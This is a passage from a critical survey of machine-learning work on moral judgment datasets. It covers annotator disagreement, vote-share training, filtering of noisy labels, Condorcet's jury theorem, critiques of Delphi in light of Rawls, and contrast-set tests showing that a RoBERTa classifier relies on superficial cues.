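When annotators split 60–40 on a case, training on the vote shares rewards the model for predicting 0.6 and penalises it heavily for near-certainty, whereas training on the majority label pushes it towards certainty even though people disagree.

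A prediction of 0.5 is still ambiguous. It can mean that people are probably evenly divided, or that they probably agree but either verdict is equally likely. To separate these possibilities, Lourie and colleagues had the model predict a distribution over possible vote splits instead of a single split. The model outputs a positive number for each verdict, and these numbers define a Dirichlet distribution, a standard way to describe uncertainty about proportions. With two verdicts, the average prediction is 0.5 whether both numbers are 50 or both are 0.1, but values of 50 put most of the probability near an even split, while values of 0.1 put most of it near unanimity for one verdict or the other.

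### How well a model could do on divided cases

Even a perfect prediction has a loss of 0.673 on Mara's case, because people do disagree about it. A raw score therefore doesn't show how much room a model has to improve. Lourie and colleagues estimated the best possible score by imagining an oracle that knows the exact probability that a random voter would choose each verdict, but not how the actual voters voted. Their method has three steps:

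- They assume that the probabilities for all the anecdotes follow one Dirichlet distribution, and fit it to the votes in the dataset.
- For each anecdote, they combine this distribution with the actual votes to find which probabilities are plausible.
- They average the oracle's loss over those plausible probabilities.

If every possible split is equally likely before the votes are counted, the oracle's expected loss on Mara's ten votes is about 0.717. This is higher than 0.673 because the oracle predicts the share of all voters who would condemn the lie, which is probably not exactly the 60% found among these ten. In simulations, the estimate of the best cross-entropy was within about 1% of the true value, even with three annotators per case.

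On the anecdotes, the estimated best possible loss was 0.742, and the best model, a version of RoBERTa, scored 1.030. A model that ignored the story and always predicted the overall vote frequencies would score roughly 1.13, so RoBERTa had learned fairly little about individual stories.

RoBERTa did better on a companion set of 10,000 pairs of short actions, in which crowd workers chose the less ethical action. In one pair, all five workers judged telling a mother and grandmother to keep their toddler quiet in the library less ethical than putting parsley on a roommate's scrambled eggs. RoBERTa scored 0.566 on this set, where the estimated best score was 0.498 and guessing would score 0.693. Lourie and colleagues suggest that the models had more trouble with complicated stories than with basic moral judgments. Current language models follow long stories much better, so the gap on the anecdotes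 is mainly of historical interest.

Training RoBERTa on vote shares instead of majority labels helped only slightly. Its loss on the development set, which researchers use for tuning, fell from 1.043 to 1.027, and from 0.578 to 0.570 on the pairs. The better reason to keep the votes is that, unlike majority labels, they show which cases divided the annotators.

### UniMoral and the annotators' own values

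A 6–4 vote doesn't show who the four dissenters are or whether they would also dissent in the next case. Kumar and Jurgens (2025), in *Are Rules Meant to be Broken?*, tried to provide this information with UniMoral, a dataset in Arabic, Chinese, English, Hindi, Russian and Spanish. It has 488 scenarios in each language, and three people judged each one. Some scenarios are based on dilemmas from psychological tests and others on Reddit posts. In one, a police officer has orders to arrest his cousin on evidence he finds weak.

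For 194 of the scenarios, the annotators recorded several stages of their moral reasoning. They chose between two actions, explained the choice and described its likely consequence. They then rated from 1 to 5 how well the action fitted each of four ethical principles, such as following rules or respecting people's rights, and how strongly emotion, culture, law and other factors had influenced them. For the other 294 scenarios, they only chose an action.

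Annotators also completed two standard questionnaires and wrote a short description of themselves. One questionnaire measures six moral values, including care, loyalty and purity, and the other measures cultural values such as individualism and acceptance of unequal power. With this information, researchers could test whether people who value loyalty more are more willing to lie for a friend.

Kumar and Jurgens report that annotators in every language chose the first and second actions almost equally often, and take this as a sign that preferences vary. The nearly even split is weak evidence, because it would also occur if everyone agreed on every scenario and the preferred action was listed first half the time.

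They then tested whether language models could use the information to predict an annotator's choice. They gave three fairly small models one kind of information at a time: the person's moral values, their cultural values, their self-description or an example of a past decision. Averaged over models and languages, the scores for all four were between 55 and 57 out of 100. Moral values gave the highest score, but it wasn't significantly above chance. They also never tested the models without information about the annotator, so the study can't show how much any of it helped. Its conclusion that such information "greatly enhance[s] performance" is therefore much too strong, at least for predicting choices.

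The models did somewhat better when asked to name the ethical principle behind a choice. Giving them an earlier answer from the same person raised their scores significantly above chance, while giving them the questionnaires did not. Larger models might make better use of the questionnaires. Broad values may also be a poor guide to particular verdicts, since two people who both care about loyalty can disagree about whether it requires Mara to lie.

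### The Annotator Layer

Another approach is to learn each annotator's habits directly from their labels. *Learning Moral Diversity* (Ren, Mitchell and Roughan, 2026) does this with 35,108 tweets that 23 trained annotators had labelled for moral foundations. For each foundation, an annotator marked whether a tweet expressed its virtue (such as care), its vice (harm) or neither, rather than judging right and wrong.

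The simpler version of their model works as follows:

1. The language model BERT turns the tweet into a list of 768 numbers, which is the same for every annotator.
2. A further layer turns this list into three scores, one each for virtue, vice and neither.
3. The Annotator Layer adds three numbers that belong to one annotator, a learned bias for or against each label.
4. The model converts the adjusted scores into probabilities and predicts that annotator's label.

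Training adjusts the shared part and the biases together to fit the individual labels. A penalty keeps the average bias near zero, so the biases describe how annotators differ from one another. With 23 annotators and three labels, this version adds only 69 numbers to the model.

The same idea would work for verdicts on Mara's lie. Suppose the shared model gives "wrong" a score 0.4 higher than "acceptable", which corresponds to a 60% probability of "wrong". A strict annotator's bias of +1 towards "wrong" raises that probability to 80%, and a lenient annotator's bias of −1 lowers it to 35%.

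But a fixed bias applies equally to every scenario, so it can't represent someone who forgives lies told for friends but condemns lies told for money. The more flexible version turns the text into 256 numbers and gives each annotator a separate set of weights on them, so the content that affects the predicted label can differ between annotators.

The table shows how well BERT alone predicts individual labels and how many points each version of the Annotator Layer adds. The figures are macro F1 scores out of 100, rounded to whole points. Macro F1 gives rare and common labels equal weight.

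| Foundation | BERT alone | Gain from annotator biases | Gain from annotator weights |
|---|---|---|---|
| Purity | 56 | +6 | +17 |
| Authority | 57 | +7 | +14 |
| Loyalty | 62 | +2 | +8 |
| Care | 67 | +3 | +8 |
| Fairness | 70 | +1 | +5 |
| Average | 63 | +4 | +10 |

An average gain of ten points is large and shows that much of the disagreement follows patterns, since a model could not learn to predict random mistakes. The gains are largest for purity and authority, where the annotators agreed least.

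It is less clear whether the patterns reflect annotators' moral values. When Ren and colleagues replaced the learned biases with a simple measure of how often each annotator used each label, the model did about as well. Someone may label few tweets as moral because of their values, or because they understood the instructions narrowly. The more flexible weights could capture finer differences, but Ren and colleagues couldn't check this because they had no information about the annotators' politics or moral values.

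The method also works poorly when a user needs one answer. Ren and colleagues produced a combined label by predicting what all 23 annotators would say about a tweet, averaging the probabilities and choosing the likeliest label. The version with simple biases roughly matched an ordinary BERT model trained on combined labels, but the version with separate weights did substantially worse. They explain that each annotator had labelled only some of the tweets, and some groups of annotators had no tweets in common. The averaging therefore relies on guesses about how people would judge topics they had never labelled. They acknowledge that many applications need a single label, and that better ways to combine the predictions have yet to be found.

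*Who Do Perspectivist Models Predict Well?* (Lowmanstone, Sivakumar and colleagues, 2026) compared several kinds of model that predict individual annotators, using a large collection of datasets with ratings on a scale. The models generally did better for annotators who tended to agree with others. They therefore tend to be least accurate for the people whose views a majority label leaves out, which is a problem if they are meant to represent minorities.

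### The case for removing noisy judgments

Other researchers clean the data before training. Mokhberian, Hopp and colleagues tested two ways to do this on tweets, news articles and Reddit comments labelled for moral foundations (*Noise Audits Improve Moral Foundation Classification*, 2022).

One method removes whole texts on which annotators disagree. It measures disagreement by entropy, −Σ pⱼ log pⱼ, where pⱼ is the share of labels of type j. Entropy is zero when everyone agrees and 0.673 for the 6–4 vote on Mara's lie, which is also the lowest possible loss in the first table.

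The other method removes single judgments and can keep the rest of the labels for the same text. It uses a language model to measure how similar texts are in meaning, then gives each judgment a silhouette coefficient:

s = (b − a) / max(a, b)

Here a is the text's average distance from other texts with the same label, and b is its average distance from texts with the nearest different label. Suppose one annotator labels Mara's lie "acceptable", and the scenario averages a distance of 0.8 from others labelled "acceptable" and 0.6 from those labelled "wrong". The coefficient is (0.6 − 0.8) / 0.8 = −0.25, which makes the judgment a candidate for removal.

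Removing the judgments with the lowest coefficients improved classification on all three datasets, while removing the same amount at random did not. Removing high-entropy texts clearly helped only on the tweets. It made little difference to the Reddit comments and none to the news articles, where many passages had just one label and so appeared to have no disagreement.

These results support the claim that some labels are noise, but they overstate the benefit of removing it. Mokhberian and colleagues filtered the data before dividing it into training and test sets, so they also removed hard cases from the test set. It would be fairer to train on filtered data and test on unfiltered data.

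Neither method shows why a judgment is unusual. In one of the paper's examples of high-entropy tweets, annotators labelled "no justice, no peace" as "degradation" and "non-moral", which look like mistakes. Another example is a tweet celebrating the arrest of six police officers after the death of Freddie Gray. Mokhberian and colleagues say that its labels depend on whether the annotator supports the police. An entropy filter would remove both tweets. The researchers warn that filtering could remove the views of particular groups, and suggest adjusting it to protect minorities' judgments.

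Some of the same researchers later argued, in *Don't Blame the Data, Blame the Model* (Anand, Mokhberian and colleagues, 2024), that disputed texts are often usable. They studied offensive language and hate speech. Models trained on combined labels were less confident about texts that divided annotators, and earlier work had treated low confidence as a sign of a wrong label. But on the texts that were hardest for these models, a model that predicts each annotator's label was more confident about the minority's labels than the majority's. In several examples, the majority label seemed wrong to the researchers, as when most annotators labelled a joke about a church shooting as not offensive.

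This is a good reason not to assume that the minority made the error. But it doesn't show that both sides were usually right, because one would expect the majority to be mistaken on the texts where a model doubts its label. The model also needed many labels from each annotator. In a dataset with about 17 labels per annotator, it confidently learned more than one label for only about 12% of the disputed texts.

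Even those who defend keeping disagreement do some filtering. Workers had to pass a reliability check, based on how well they agreed with other workers, before they could judge the pairs of actions in Scruples. Such a check keeps out people who click at random, but it may also keep out careful people with unusual views.

### Telling an error from a disagreement

The simplest test is to ask the same person again. In *On The Stability of Moral Preferences* (2024), Boerstler, Keswani and colleagues had people choose which of two patients should receive a kidney, in up to ten sessions over two weeks. In the larger of their two studies, each session presented six of the choices twice, with the patients and their details in a different order. Three of these six choices were meant to be easy, and the other three were meant to divide people. The results below are for the 52 people who answered at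 least half of the questions.

| Choice | Split of all answers | How often a person gave their own usual answer |
|---|---|---|
| Three easy choices | over 99% to under 1% | 99% or more |
| First divisive choice | 63% to 37% | 86% |
| Second divisive choice | 53% to 47% | 86% |
| Third divisive choice | 72% to 28% | 88% |

People answering at random 20 times would give their more common answer about 59% of the time. The near-even split on the second divisive choice therefore comes mostly from lasting differences between people. Slips were also rare, as participants had to confirm each choice and went back to change it less than 2% of the time.

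Still, on divisive choices people departed from their usual answer about one time in seven. They don't seem to have been rushing, because the unusual answers took longer on average. Boerstler and colleagues estimated how much weight each person gave to features such as years of life gained, and found that people changed their answers more when the two patients scored almost equally by those weights. These changes reflect indecision rather than carelessness or disagreement with others. An annotator who is undecided about Mara's lie could record that with a "not sure" option or a rating, but a single forced verdict makes them look firmly on one side.

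People looked less stable in a second analysis. The researchers trained a separate model on each session and compared their predictions for all possible pairs of patients. Models of the same person from different sessions agreed on about 80% of pairs, and models of different people agreed on about 73%. Part of the inconsistency comes from the small amount of data per session, since models of a simulated person who followed fixed rules agreed only 89% of the time. But the gap between 80% and 73% is narrow, so a single session may not reflect someone's settled values.

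Asking annotators for their reasons can reveal mistakes that repeating the question would miss. In *VariErr NLI* (2024), a study of whether one sentence follows from another, annotators explained their labels and later judged whether the explanations, including their own, supported the labels. A label counts as an error if the person who gave it no longer stands by it. In Mara's case, "acceptable, because her friend really was ill" is a misreading that its writer would probably withdraw, while "acceptable, because employers have no right to know about job interviews" is a moral position. The test is fair to minority views because it doesn't depend on how many others agree, but it takes much more work than collecting verdicts.

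Jinadu and Ding (2023), in *Noise Correction on Subjective Datasets*, try to combine the two approaches automatically. They point out that fatigue and changes of opinion can distort annotations, and their method corrects suspicious labels while still modelling several annotators. Designers can adjust the method to encourage or discourage disagreement, which is useful, but somebody still has to decide how much disagreement is genuine.

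Designers can also reduce disagreement before it reaches the data by training annotators or having them discuss difficult cases. But higher agreement isn't always an improvement. *Does AI Assistance Preserve or Collapse Disagreement?* (2025), a study of video labelling, notes that agreement can rise because arbitrary variation falls or because meaningful differences between annotators are lost.

*The Moral Foundations Weibo Corpus* (Cao, Hu and colleagues, 2024) gives the same warning about moral labels. The corpus contains 25,671 posts from the Chinese social media platform Weibo. Its coding guide discusses a post that calls everything going on with abortion "reprehensible". An annotator might label this as a concern about fairness to women if they assume the writer is a secular liberal, or about purity if they assume the writer is a conservative Christian. According to the guide, annotators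 should rely mainly on what a text states explicitly, and low agreement among trained annotators may mean that the link between a text and a moral foundation is weak or doesn't exist. Too much discussion would hide this and make the labels look more reliable than they are, so training should give annotators a shared understanding "without fabricating agreement".

Cao and colleagues did not fully follow this advice. Agreement on their corpus ranged from a kappa of 0.92 for posts about protecting animals to 0.45 for posts about people's livelihoods. The annotators discussed the posts on which they disagreed until they reached a consensus. Majority votes determined the final labels, and each post kept only its most significant label. A classifier trained on those labels cannot learn that the annotators found posts about livelihoods much harder to agree on than posts about animals.

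## The view that labelled dilemmas cannot teach ethics

The researchers discussed so far disagree about what annotators should record, but most assume that better records would make a better moral classifier. Some critics reject that assumption because they think labelled cases can show what people believe about right and wrong but can't teach a classifier ethics, however many cases are labelled.

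Much of this criticism began with Delphi, a 2021 system trained on 1.7 million judgments of everyday situations. Talat, Blix and colleagues responded to it that year in *A Word on Machine Ethics*. In *On the Machine Learning of Ethical Judgments from Natural Language* (2022), they extended their argument to any system that turns a text into a moral verdict, and called such systems "unsafe at any accuracy".

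### Whether a verdict can be purely descriptive

The Delphi team described their system as a model of descriptive ethics. Talat and colleagues reply that its outputs are prescriptions, because "It's wrong" means that Mara should not do it. The website had a notice advising people not to use the outputs as advice, but on this view the outputs are still prescriptions.

They also see a contradiction in the team's pride in the diversity of its data. Conflicting opinions are welcome in a survey because people disagree. But a system that gives a single verdict can't both condemn Mara's lie and accept it, so data with conflicting verdicts is a strange basis for training it.

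Designers could partly answer this objection by changing what the model outputs. A model trained on vote shares can predict that about 60% of a certain group would call the lie wrong, which is a description of the group's views. The objection is harder to answer when a second system acts on the prediction. In the text adventure games, the artificial conscience steered the agents' choices, so its outputs worked as norms regardless of their wording.

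Loose vocabulary makes it easy to mistake a description of people's moral views for a claim about what is right. Most of the papers that Vida and colleagues reviewed don't define their moral terms, and the rest define them in different ways. One paper defines moral values as principles, another as abstract ideas and a third as underlying motivations. One paper calls moral foundations theory an ethical framework, although it is a theory in psychology. Only 16 of the 26 papers that mention a family of ethical theory go into any detail.

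One definition in their list, from a 2021 paper by Jiang and colleagues, treats morality as "socially constructed expectations about acceptability and preference". Under that definition, a survey of expectations does settle what is moral, but slavery would also have been moral in any society that expected people to accept it.

Vida and colleagues recommend that researchers name the ethical theory behind a system. Mara would then know which standard the system had applied to her, but she would still need a reason to accept it, and Vida and colleagues note that no ethical framework is universally accepted.

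### Benchmarks without an answer key

*Moral Dilemmas for Moral Machines* (LaCroix, 2022) criticises the use of dilemmas as benchmarks. A benchmark consists of a dataset and a measure of performance on it. With the Moral Machine, the dataset records whom people chose to spare in a crash, and the measure is how closely an algorithm's choices match theirs. A high score therefore shows that the algorithm agrees, on average, with some group of people. LaCroix objects that researchers present it as a measure of how ethical the algorithm is. One of the Moral Machine's creators called its purpose purely descriptive, yet three of them proposed using such data to automate ethical decisions by a kind of vote.

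LaCroix also thinks that these researchers misunderstand what dilemmas are for. The philosopher Philippa Foot introduced the trolley problem in 1967, in a discussion of abortion. Most people would divert a runaway trolley so that it kills one person instead of five. Far fewer think it permissible to push someone onto the track to stop it, though the numbers are the same. Foot explained this by proposing that duties not to harm people usually outweigh duties to help them. Her conclusion is only that, if you have these intuitions, this principle would explain them. Philosophers learn from the difference between the two cases, and a dataset that records only the popular answer to each doesn't explain that difference.

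LaCroix claims that a moral dilemma has no right answer "by design". This is too strong, because a problem can be hard by design and still have an answer, and a utilitarian would say that the trolley problem does. LaCroix concedes in a footnote that dilemmas could test a machine if philosophers had established that utilitarianism was correct. The weaker claim that there are no agreed right answers is enough to undermine the benchmark.

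The argument has less force against ETHICS, which was meant to exclude contested cases. People don't need to settle which ethical theory is true to be confident that putting a baby on a fire is wrong. But it would be a mistake to take a high score on such cases as evidence that a system can handle Mara's.

An anti-realist, who believes there are no objective moral facts, might reply that public opinion is the best standard available. LaCroix accepts that surveys are the right tool for measuring social acceptability, but asks researchers to say that this is what they are measuring. Anti-realism also gives the majority no special authority, because if there is no fact about whether Mara's lie was wrong, the six people who condemn it are no closer to the truth than the four who don't.

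### Averaging opinions, and the jury theorem

Talat and colleagues call it a category error to treat moral judgments like the guesses in a famous contest, whose average was very close to the true weight of an ox. Anyone can check an ox's weight on a scale, but no instrument measures whether a moral claim is true. Averages also preserve common prejudices. In parts of Europe, for example, most people hold hostile views of Roma, and a model trained on their judgments could inherit those views.

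Talat and colleagues add that moral opinion improves through argument. Slavery lost support partly because dissenters challenged what most people believed. A classifier trained on the majority view of the time would have labelled slavery acceptable, and nobody could have debated with it, a result Talat and colleagues call "populism without democracy".

A defender of crowds can appeal to a theorem that the Marquis de Condorcet published in 1785. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Jury Theorems* describes it as the first and simplest of its kind. Suppose that a question has two possible answers, one of them correct, and that an odd number n of judges vote independently. If each judge has a probability p of being right, the probability that the majority is right is

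P = Σ C(n, k) pᵏ (1 − p)ⁿ⁻ᵏ

where the sum runs over every k from (n + 1)/2 to n, and C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose k judges from n. The first two columns of results below come from this formula.

| Judges | Each right 60% of the time | Each right 40% of the time | Each right 60% on average, with shared errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 60% | 40% | 60% |
| 5 | 68% | 32% | 65% |
| 101 | 98% | 2% | 67% |

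If 101 independent judges are each right 60% of the time, their majority is right about 98% of the time, but if each is right only 40% of the time, the majority is right about 2% of the time. A large crowd therefore magnifies its members' tendency to be right or wrong. With five annotators, a common number for a moral dataset, a majority of people who are each right 60% of the time does only a little better than one of them alone.

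The last column shows what happens when judges tend to make the same mistakes. Suppose each judge is right 80% of the time on two-thirds of the questions. On the other third they share a prejudice, and each is right only 20% of the time. Each judge is still right 60% of the time overall. But a majority of 101 judges will get nearly all the questions in the first group right and nearly all those in the second group wrong, for a total of about 67%. Adding more judges with the same prejudice can't raise this figure.

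In their handbook chapter *Jury Theorems*, Dietrich and Spiekermann say the theorems' main metaphysical assumption is that an objectively correct answer exists. Someone who defends majority labels by denying that there are moral facts therefore can't also use Condorcet's theorem to show that majorities find them. They also argue that the theorems' requirements of independence and competence are in tension. This is plausible because people often become competent by learning from the same sources, and then share the mistakes in them. Dietrich and Spiekermann accept that larger groups tend to be more reliable, but reject the claim that huge groups are infallible.

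*Moral disagreement and the limits of AI value alignment* (Schuster and Kilov, 2025) examines a more ambitious argument for relying on crowds. Workers might be right about most easy cases, and a network trained on those cases might then judge hard ones better than the workers could. This goes beyond Condorcet's theorem, which covers votes on a given question, not how a network will answer a new one. But something similar happens in face recognition, where a network trained on clear photographs of people can often identify them in blurred photographs that humans struggle with.

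Researchers can check a face-recognition network's answers because they know who is in the test photographs. They might find that it recognises Barack Obama even in blurred images, but fails on clear images of the former Australian prime minister Kevin Rudd because its training data lacked him. Nobody has an independent record of the right answer to a contested moral case, so researchers can't tell whether the case is like the blurred picture of Obama, which the network can handle, or the clear picture of Rudd, which it can't.

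Schuster and Kilov distinguish incidental errors from systematic ones. A network can often overcome incidental errors by finding the pattern in the rest of the data, but systematic errors become part of the pattern. If most people wrongly thought a car should endanger the old to protect the young, perhaps because their culture glorifies youth, a network trained on their judgments would learn the same mistake. Someone who already suspects this bias has no reason to defer to the network.

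This objection seems right about verdicts given without reasons. It is weaker against systems that give reasons, because Mara can assess a reason herself without first establishing that its source is a moral expert.

### Missing context, and a catalogue of everyday dilemmas

Talat and colleagues also argue that a short text represents a situation poorly. They cite an experiment in which people resolved dilemmas differently when reading about them than when acting them out in virtual reality. A short text can also leave it unclear whether a question is moral, as with the Moral Choice Machine's "Should I?" questions. Delphi outputs "It's bad" for drinking soy milk with a soy allergy, which is sensible health advice but hardly a moral judgment.

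Vida and colleagues found the same weakness across the field. Of the 92 papers they reviewed, 32 used Twitter data, and a tweet's character limit leaves little room for context.

Longer scenarios are the obvious remedy, and current language models can read them. But Talat and colleagues also object that nobody knows what a representative sample of moral situations would look like. *A large-scale investigation of everyday moral dilemmas* (Yudkin, Goodwin and colleagues, 2025) partly answers this objection by studying 369,161 posts from the Reddit forum that also supplied data for ETHICS and Scruples. It defines a dilemma more loosely than philosophers do, as a difficult situation in daily life in which the morally appropriate action is uncertain.

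Three of the researchers read about 400 posts and drafted a list of dilemma types, which they then revised on further posts. More than 1,200 people used the list to code 5,090 posts, and the researchers trained a language model on the results to code the rest. The human coding took over 1,300 hours. The final catalogue has 29 types in six themes:

- **Fairness and proportionality**, such as failing to contribute one's share.
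- **Feelings**, such as having an inappropriate emotion that nobody else knows about.
- **Harm and offence**, including harm that someone risks or allows.
- **Honesty**, such as concealing information or telling a hurtful truth.
- **Relational obligation**, such as not doing what a friend expects.
- **Social norms**, such as rudeness or invading someone's privacy.

Mara's choice involves two of these types. Lying to the employer is a "misrepresentation", and refusing to lie is a "relational omission", which means not doing what someone expects in a relationship. On average, 43% of the weighted votes went against people in posts about misrepresentation, compared with 24% in posts about relational omission. This suggests that Reddit users would be more likely to forgive Mara for refusing, although her case can't be decided from averages over thousands of different stories.

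To see whether Reddit was unusual, Yudkin and colleagues asked a representative sample of 510 Americans to describe a time when they worried that they had been in the wrong. The frequencies of the 29 types of dilemma in the two samples correlated at 0.73. Dataset designers could use these frequencies to see which kinds of everyday dilemma they have neglected. This partly answers the complaint about sampling, at least for the United States, but the frequencies don't cover extreme cases, which people rarely post about.

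The evidence that people can apply the catalogue consistently is weaker than it looks. For 88% of posts, at least two coders agreed on a type, but coders picked an average of 2.8 types per post. If three people each picked three types at random, at least two of them would share a type about 66% of the time.

One result also supports the critics. About 80% of the posts mentioned an identifiable relationship, such as a mother or a boyfriend, and the kinds of dilemma varied with the relationship. A phrase such as "ignoring a phone call" omits the relationship. The catalogue also can't resolve LaCroix's objection, because it shows which dilemmas people face and how others vote on them, without providing a correct answer to any of them.

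### The reply from Rawls

Jiang and colleagues defend Delphi by appealing to Rawls, whose 1951 proposal it follows. If Rawls anticipated their method, learning ethics from judgments has a respectable precedent in moral philosophy.

But in *Outline of a Decision Procedure for Ethics*, Rawls (1951) proposed using only certain people's judgments, and only some of those. The table compares some of his requirements with Delphi's training data.

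| Rawls's requirement | Delphi's training data |
|---|---|
| Judges who know the facts, keep an open mind, allow for their own biases and can imagine other people's interests | Crowd workers, described only by their demographics |
| A real conflict of interests, not a hypothetical one | Short written situations, some adapted from real posts |
| Careful inquiry into the facts, with a fair hearing for everyone concerned | Usually a phrase or a few sentences |
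| Similar judgments by competent people at other times and places | Judgments mainly from Americans in the early twenty-first century |
| Principles in ordinary language that lead to the same judgments | Numbers in a network, which produce verdicts |

Delphi meets Rawls's other requirements quite well. He wanted judges with nothing to gain from the decision, familiar cases that were not especially difficult, and intuitive judgments not deduced from a theory. Crowd workers judging everyday situations generally meet these conditions.

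The most serious difference is in the last row. Rawls wanted what he called an explication, a set of principles that any competent person could consciously apply to reach the same judgments. He distinguished this from a psychological or sociological study of why people judge as they do. Delphi predicts judgments but provides no principles to examine. The fixed scores that Goel and colleagues recovered from their Moral Machine network come closer to an explication, since a person could add them up by hand. However, Rawls would have excluded the choices they explain because those choices are hypothetical.

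Rawls would also have excluded Mara's case if competent judges remained divided over it, because he saw no reason to trust a judgment on which competent people disagree. He meant the procedure to find principles in clear cases first, and he only presumed that those principles would approximate reasonable ones.

The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *John Rawls (1921—2002)* describes Rawls's 1951 article as an early attempt at the central question of his mature theory. In that later work, he argued that ethics has to "work from both ends". People adjust their principles to fit their judgments of cases, but they also give up judgments that conflict with principles they have good reason to keep. This process, called reflective equilibrium, gives Jiang and colleagues an answer to the objection about popular prejudice, because people can reject a common opinion that conflicts with a principle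 of justice.

Delphi's researchers acknowledge that it does not fully combine bottom-up learning from people's judgments with top-down moral principles, and they offer two extensions as first steps. For Delphi+, they selected 78,131 queries from the public demonstration, many about race, gender and other identities, and had crowd workers correct Delphi's answers. This reduced the system's measured bias. The researchers chose the questions with justice in mind, but the answers were still crowd workers' opinions, and the researchers did not use a moral principle to overrule them.

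The second extension, Delphi-Hybrid, does use explicit principles. It works in four steps:

1. Software breaks a situation into parts and writes paraphrases of it.
2. Delphi produces a verdict on each part and paraphrase, while rules based on ten principles from the philosopher Bernard Gert, such as "do not kill", produce further verdicts.
3. The system links these verdicts in a graph that shows which of them conflict.
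4. A solver finds the most consistent combination, which determines the final verdict.

For "mass genocide for greater good", Delphi classifies "achieve a greater good" as positive and "mass genocide" as negative. The rule against killing also gives a negative verdict, and so does the system as a whole. The system's accuracy was 3.7% higher than that of Delphi alone on morally charged queries chosen to be difficult, but 2.0% lower on the ordinary test data.

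The graph makes it much easier to see where a verdict came from, but it is an incomplete version of reflective equilibrium. In Rawls's method, a conflict between a principle and a judgment is a reason to revise one or the other. The solver can set aside a judgment or the result of a rule in one case, but Gert's principles and Delphi's training stay the same for the next. Jiang and colleagues say Delphi is not ready to serve as an authority on everyday ethical decisions. The appeal to Rawls supports using Delphi as a source of evidence for moral inquiry in which people do the revising.

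### Who may decide for others

People sometimes accept a decision they think is wrong, such as an election result, as politically legitimate. Schuster and Kilov argue that crowdsourcing can neither make a system a moral expert nor give it this legitimacy. In a referendum on whether past drug abuse should affect a patient's place on a transplant list, voters can debate a known policy and see how their votes decide the result. Annotators who judge transplant cases don't debate the policy, because it doesn't exist until training ends. Even then, nobody can say how a particular label affected it.

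Schuster and Kilov extend the argument to two newer methods. In reinforcement learning from human feedback, people compare a model's outputs, and training rewards the kind they prefer. In constitutional AI, a model learns from written principles. Anthropic asked about 1,000 Americans to help choose such principles, and they cast 38,252 votes on 1,127 statements. That exercise resembles a democratic procedure, but the participants couldn't foresee how training would turn "prioritise the common good" into advice on prison sentences, for example.

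Legislators can't foresee every use of their laws either. Schuster and Kilov accept that people have reason to tolerate decisions by unelected officials, provided that elected bodies oversee the officials and the officials can justify their decisions. They propose the same two conditions for AI. Their conclusion therefore leaves room for labelled data, since a hospital could use a trained classifier if patients could obtain the real reasons for its decisions and challenge them. Current systems can easily produce a plausible justification, but it may not match the process that led to the decision.

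Talat and colleagues doubt that a classifier should have such a role at all. The annotators could be held responsible for their own judgments, but they don't control the new verdicts a classifier derives from them, and a machine can't be held responsible for anything. Talat and colleagues prefer safety measures that require no moral reasoning, such as seat belts, and tools that leave the decision to a person. This is a good policy for cars and hospitals, but it is harder to apply to a general language model that Mara asks for advice, because even a refusal to judge may affect what she tells the employer.

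## Whether a correct label shows a grasp of the moral content

A classifier could label Mara's lie "wrong" because she deceived her friend's employer, because the scenario contains the word "skipped", or because most of the lies in its training data ended badly. The label is the same in all three cases, so we can't determine which reason applies from a score for matching people's labels.

*Moral Competence Before Moral Content* (2026) distinguishes moral performance, which is producing acceptable answers, from moral competence, which is producing them for morally appropriate reasons. The distinction comes from a 2026 paper in *Nature* by Haas and colleagues. They also describe the facsimile problem, which *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026) explains as the difficulty of knowing whether a model is reasoning about a moral problem or reproducing patterns from its training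 data. The distinction matters in practice because, according to an article from the University of Alabama at Birmingham, people need evidence that a model will be right in untested cases before they rely on it to allocate organ transplants, and Haas and colleagues think competence is probably the best evidence of that.

The main views on annotation predict different responses to small changes in a scenario:

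| View | Prediction |
|---|---|
| Experts should name the features | A classifier trained on text will pick up accidental cues, which a classifier limited to named features cannot do |
| A network should learn the features | With enough varied examples, verdicts will change only when the morally important facts change |
| Annotators should mark norms and reasons | A classifier trained with the relevant norm will use it, even if the wording is misleading |
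| Disagreement should be kept | Verdicts will be least stable on the cases that divide people |
| Labelled dilemmas cannot teach ethics | A classifier can reach high accuracy and still depend on the wrong things |

### Editing a few words of a story

In *Some Issues in Predictive Ethics Modeling*, Fitzgerald (2024) tested these ideas with contrast sets made by editing the first 333 rows of Moral Stories. The classifier was a version of RoBERTa trained on the action, its context and its consequence. It labelled 99.55% of the unedited test stories correctly, close to the 99.8% that Fitzgerald quotes for the original researchers' model.

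There were four kinds of edit. The table splits the wording edits into those that state a verdict and those that only imply one.

| Edit | Example | Should the label change? | Stories | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A detail that reverses the right answer | Todd cleans his sneakers to get ready for a dance, not for school | Yes | 188 | 51.6% |
| Wording that states a verdict | Dave "behaves inappropriately by" sympathising with Janet | No | 227 | 77.1% |
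| Wording that implies a verdict | Murray "threateningly" puts out a hand for a cat to sniff | No | 101 | 59.4% |
| A misleading norm | "It's rude to wake people up" becomes "It's rude to let people sleep in too late" | No | 180 | 98.3% |
| A different name or gender | Jane becomes Sekou | No | 324 | 100% |

The classifier had labeled nearly all the original stories correctly, and each of these edits reversed the correct label, so it would have scored close to zero if it had ignored the edits. The 51.6% in the first row should therefore be compared with zero rather than with the 50% expected from guessing. It means the classifier changed its verdict about half the time, far less often than a careful reader would.

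The classifier was right on 71% of the stories in which Fitzgerald changed the setting, but on only six of the 23 with a replaced or altered object. In one story with an altered object, a girl gives her classmates candy cigarettes instead of real ones, which makes the norm against pressuring people to smoke irrelevant. Fitzgerald suggests that the classifier had learned to give more weight to the setting, which Moral Stories usually puts at the start, than to objects mentioned later.

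The stories' endings may also explain the drop in accuracy. Emelin and colleagues found that a model could correctly label 98–99% of their stories from the action and its consequence alone. Many of Fitzgerald's edits reverse the label but keep the tone of the ending. Todd's preparations for school were "immoral" because he then failed a test. In the edited version he prepares for a dance, which is "moral", but he dances badly, so the story still ends in disappointment. A classifier that relied on endings would mislabel the edited story even if it had no particular difficulty with dances or sneakers. Repeating the test without the consequences would show how much of the drop comes from relying on endings.

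Endings may also explain why misleading norms had so little effect. The labels in Moral Stories record whether an action follows the norm, so a classifier that compares the two should often change its verdict when "It is good to confess your feelings" becomes a norm against confessing them. In all 27 stories where the norm went from approval to disapproval like this, the classifier kept the original label. It seems to have barely used the norm, although Fitzgerald treats the 98.3% as a success because the changed norms didn't mislead the classifier. This is a problem for the view that annotators should mark norms, since a model may not use them when an easier clue is available.

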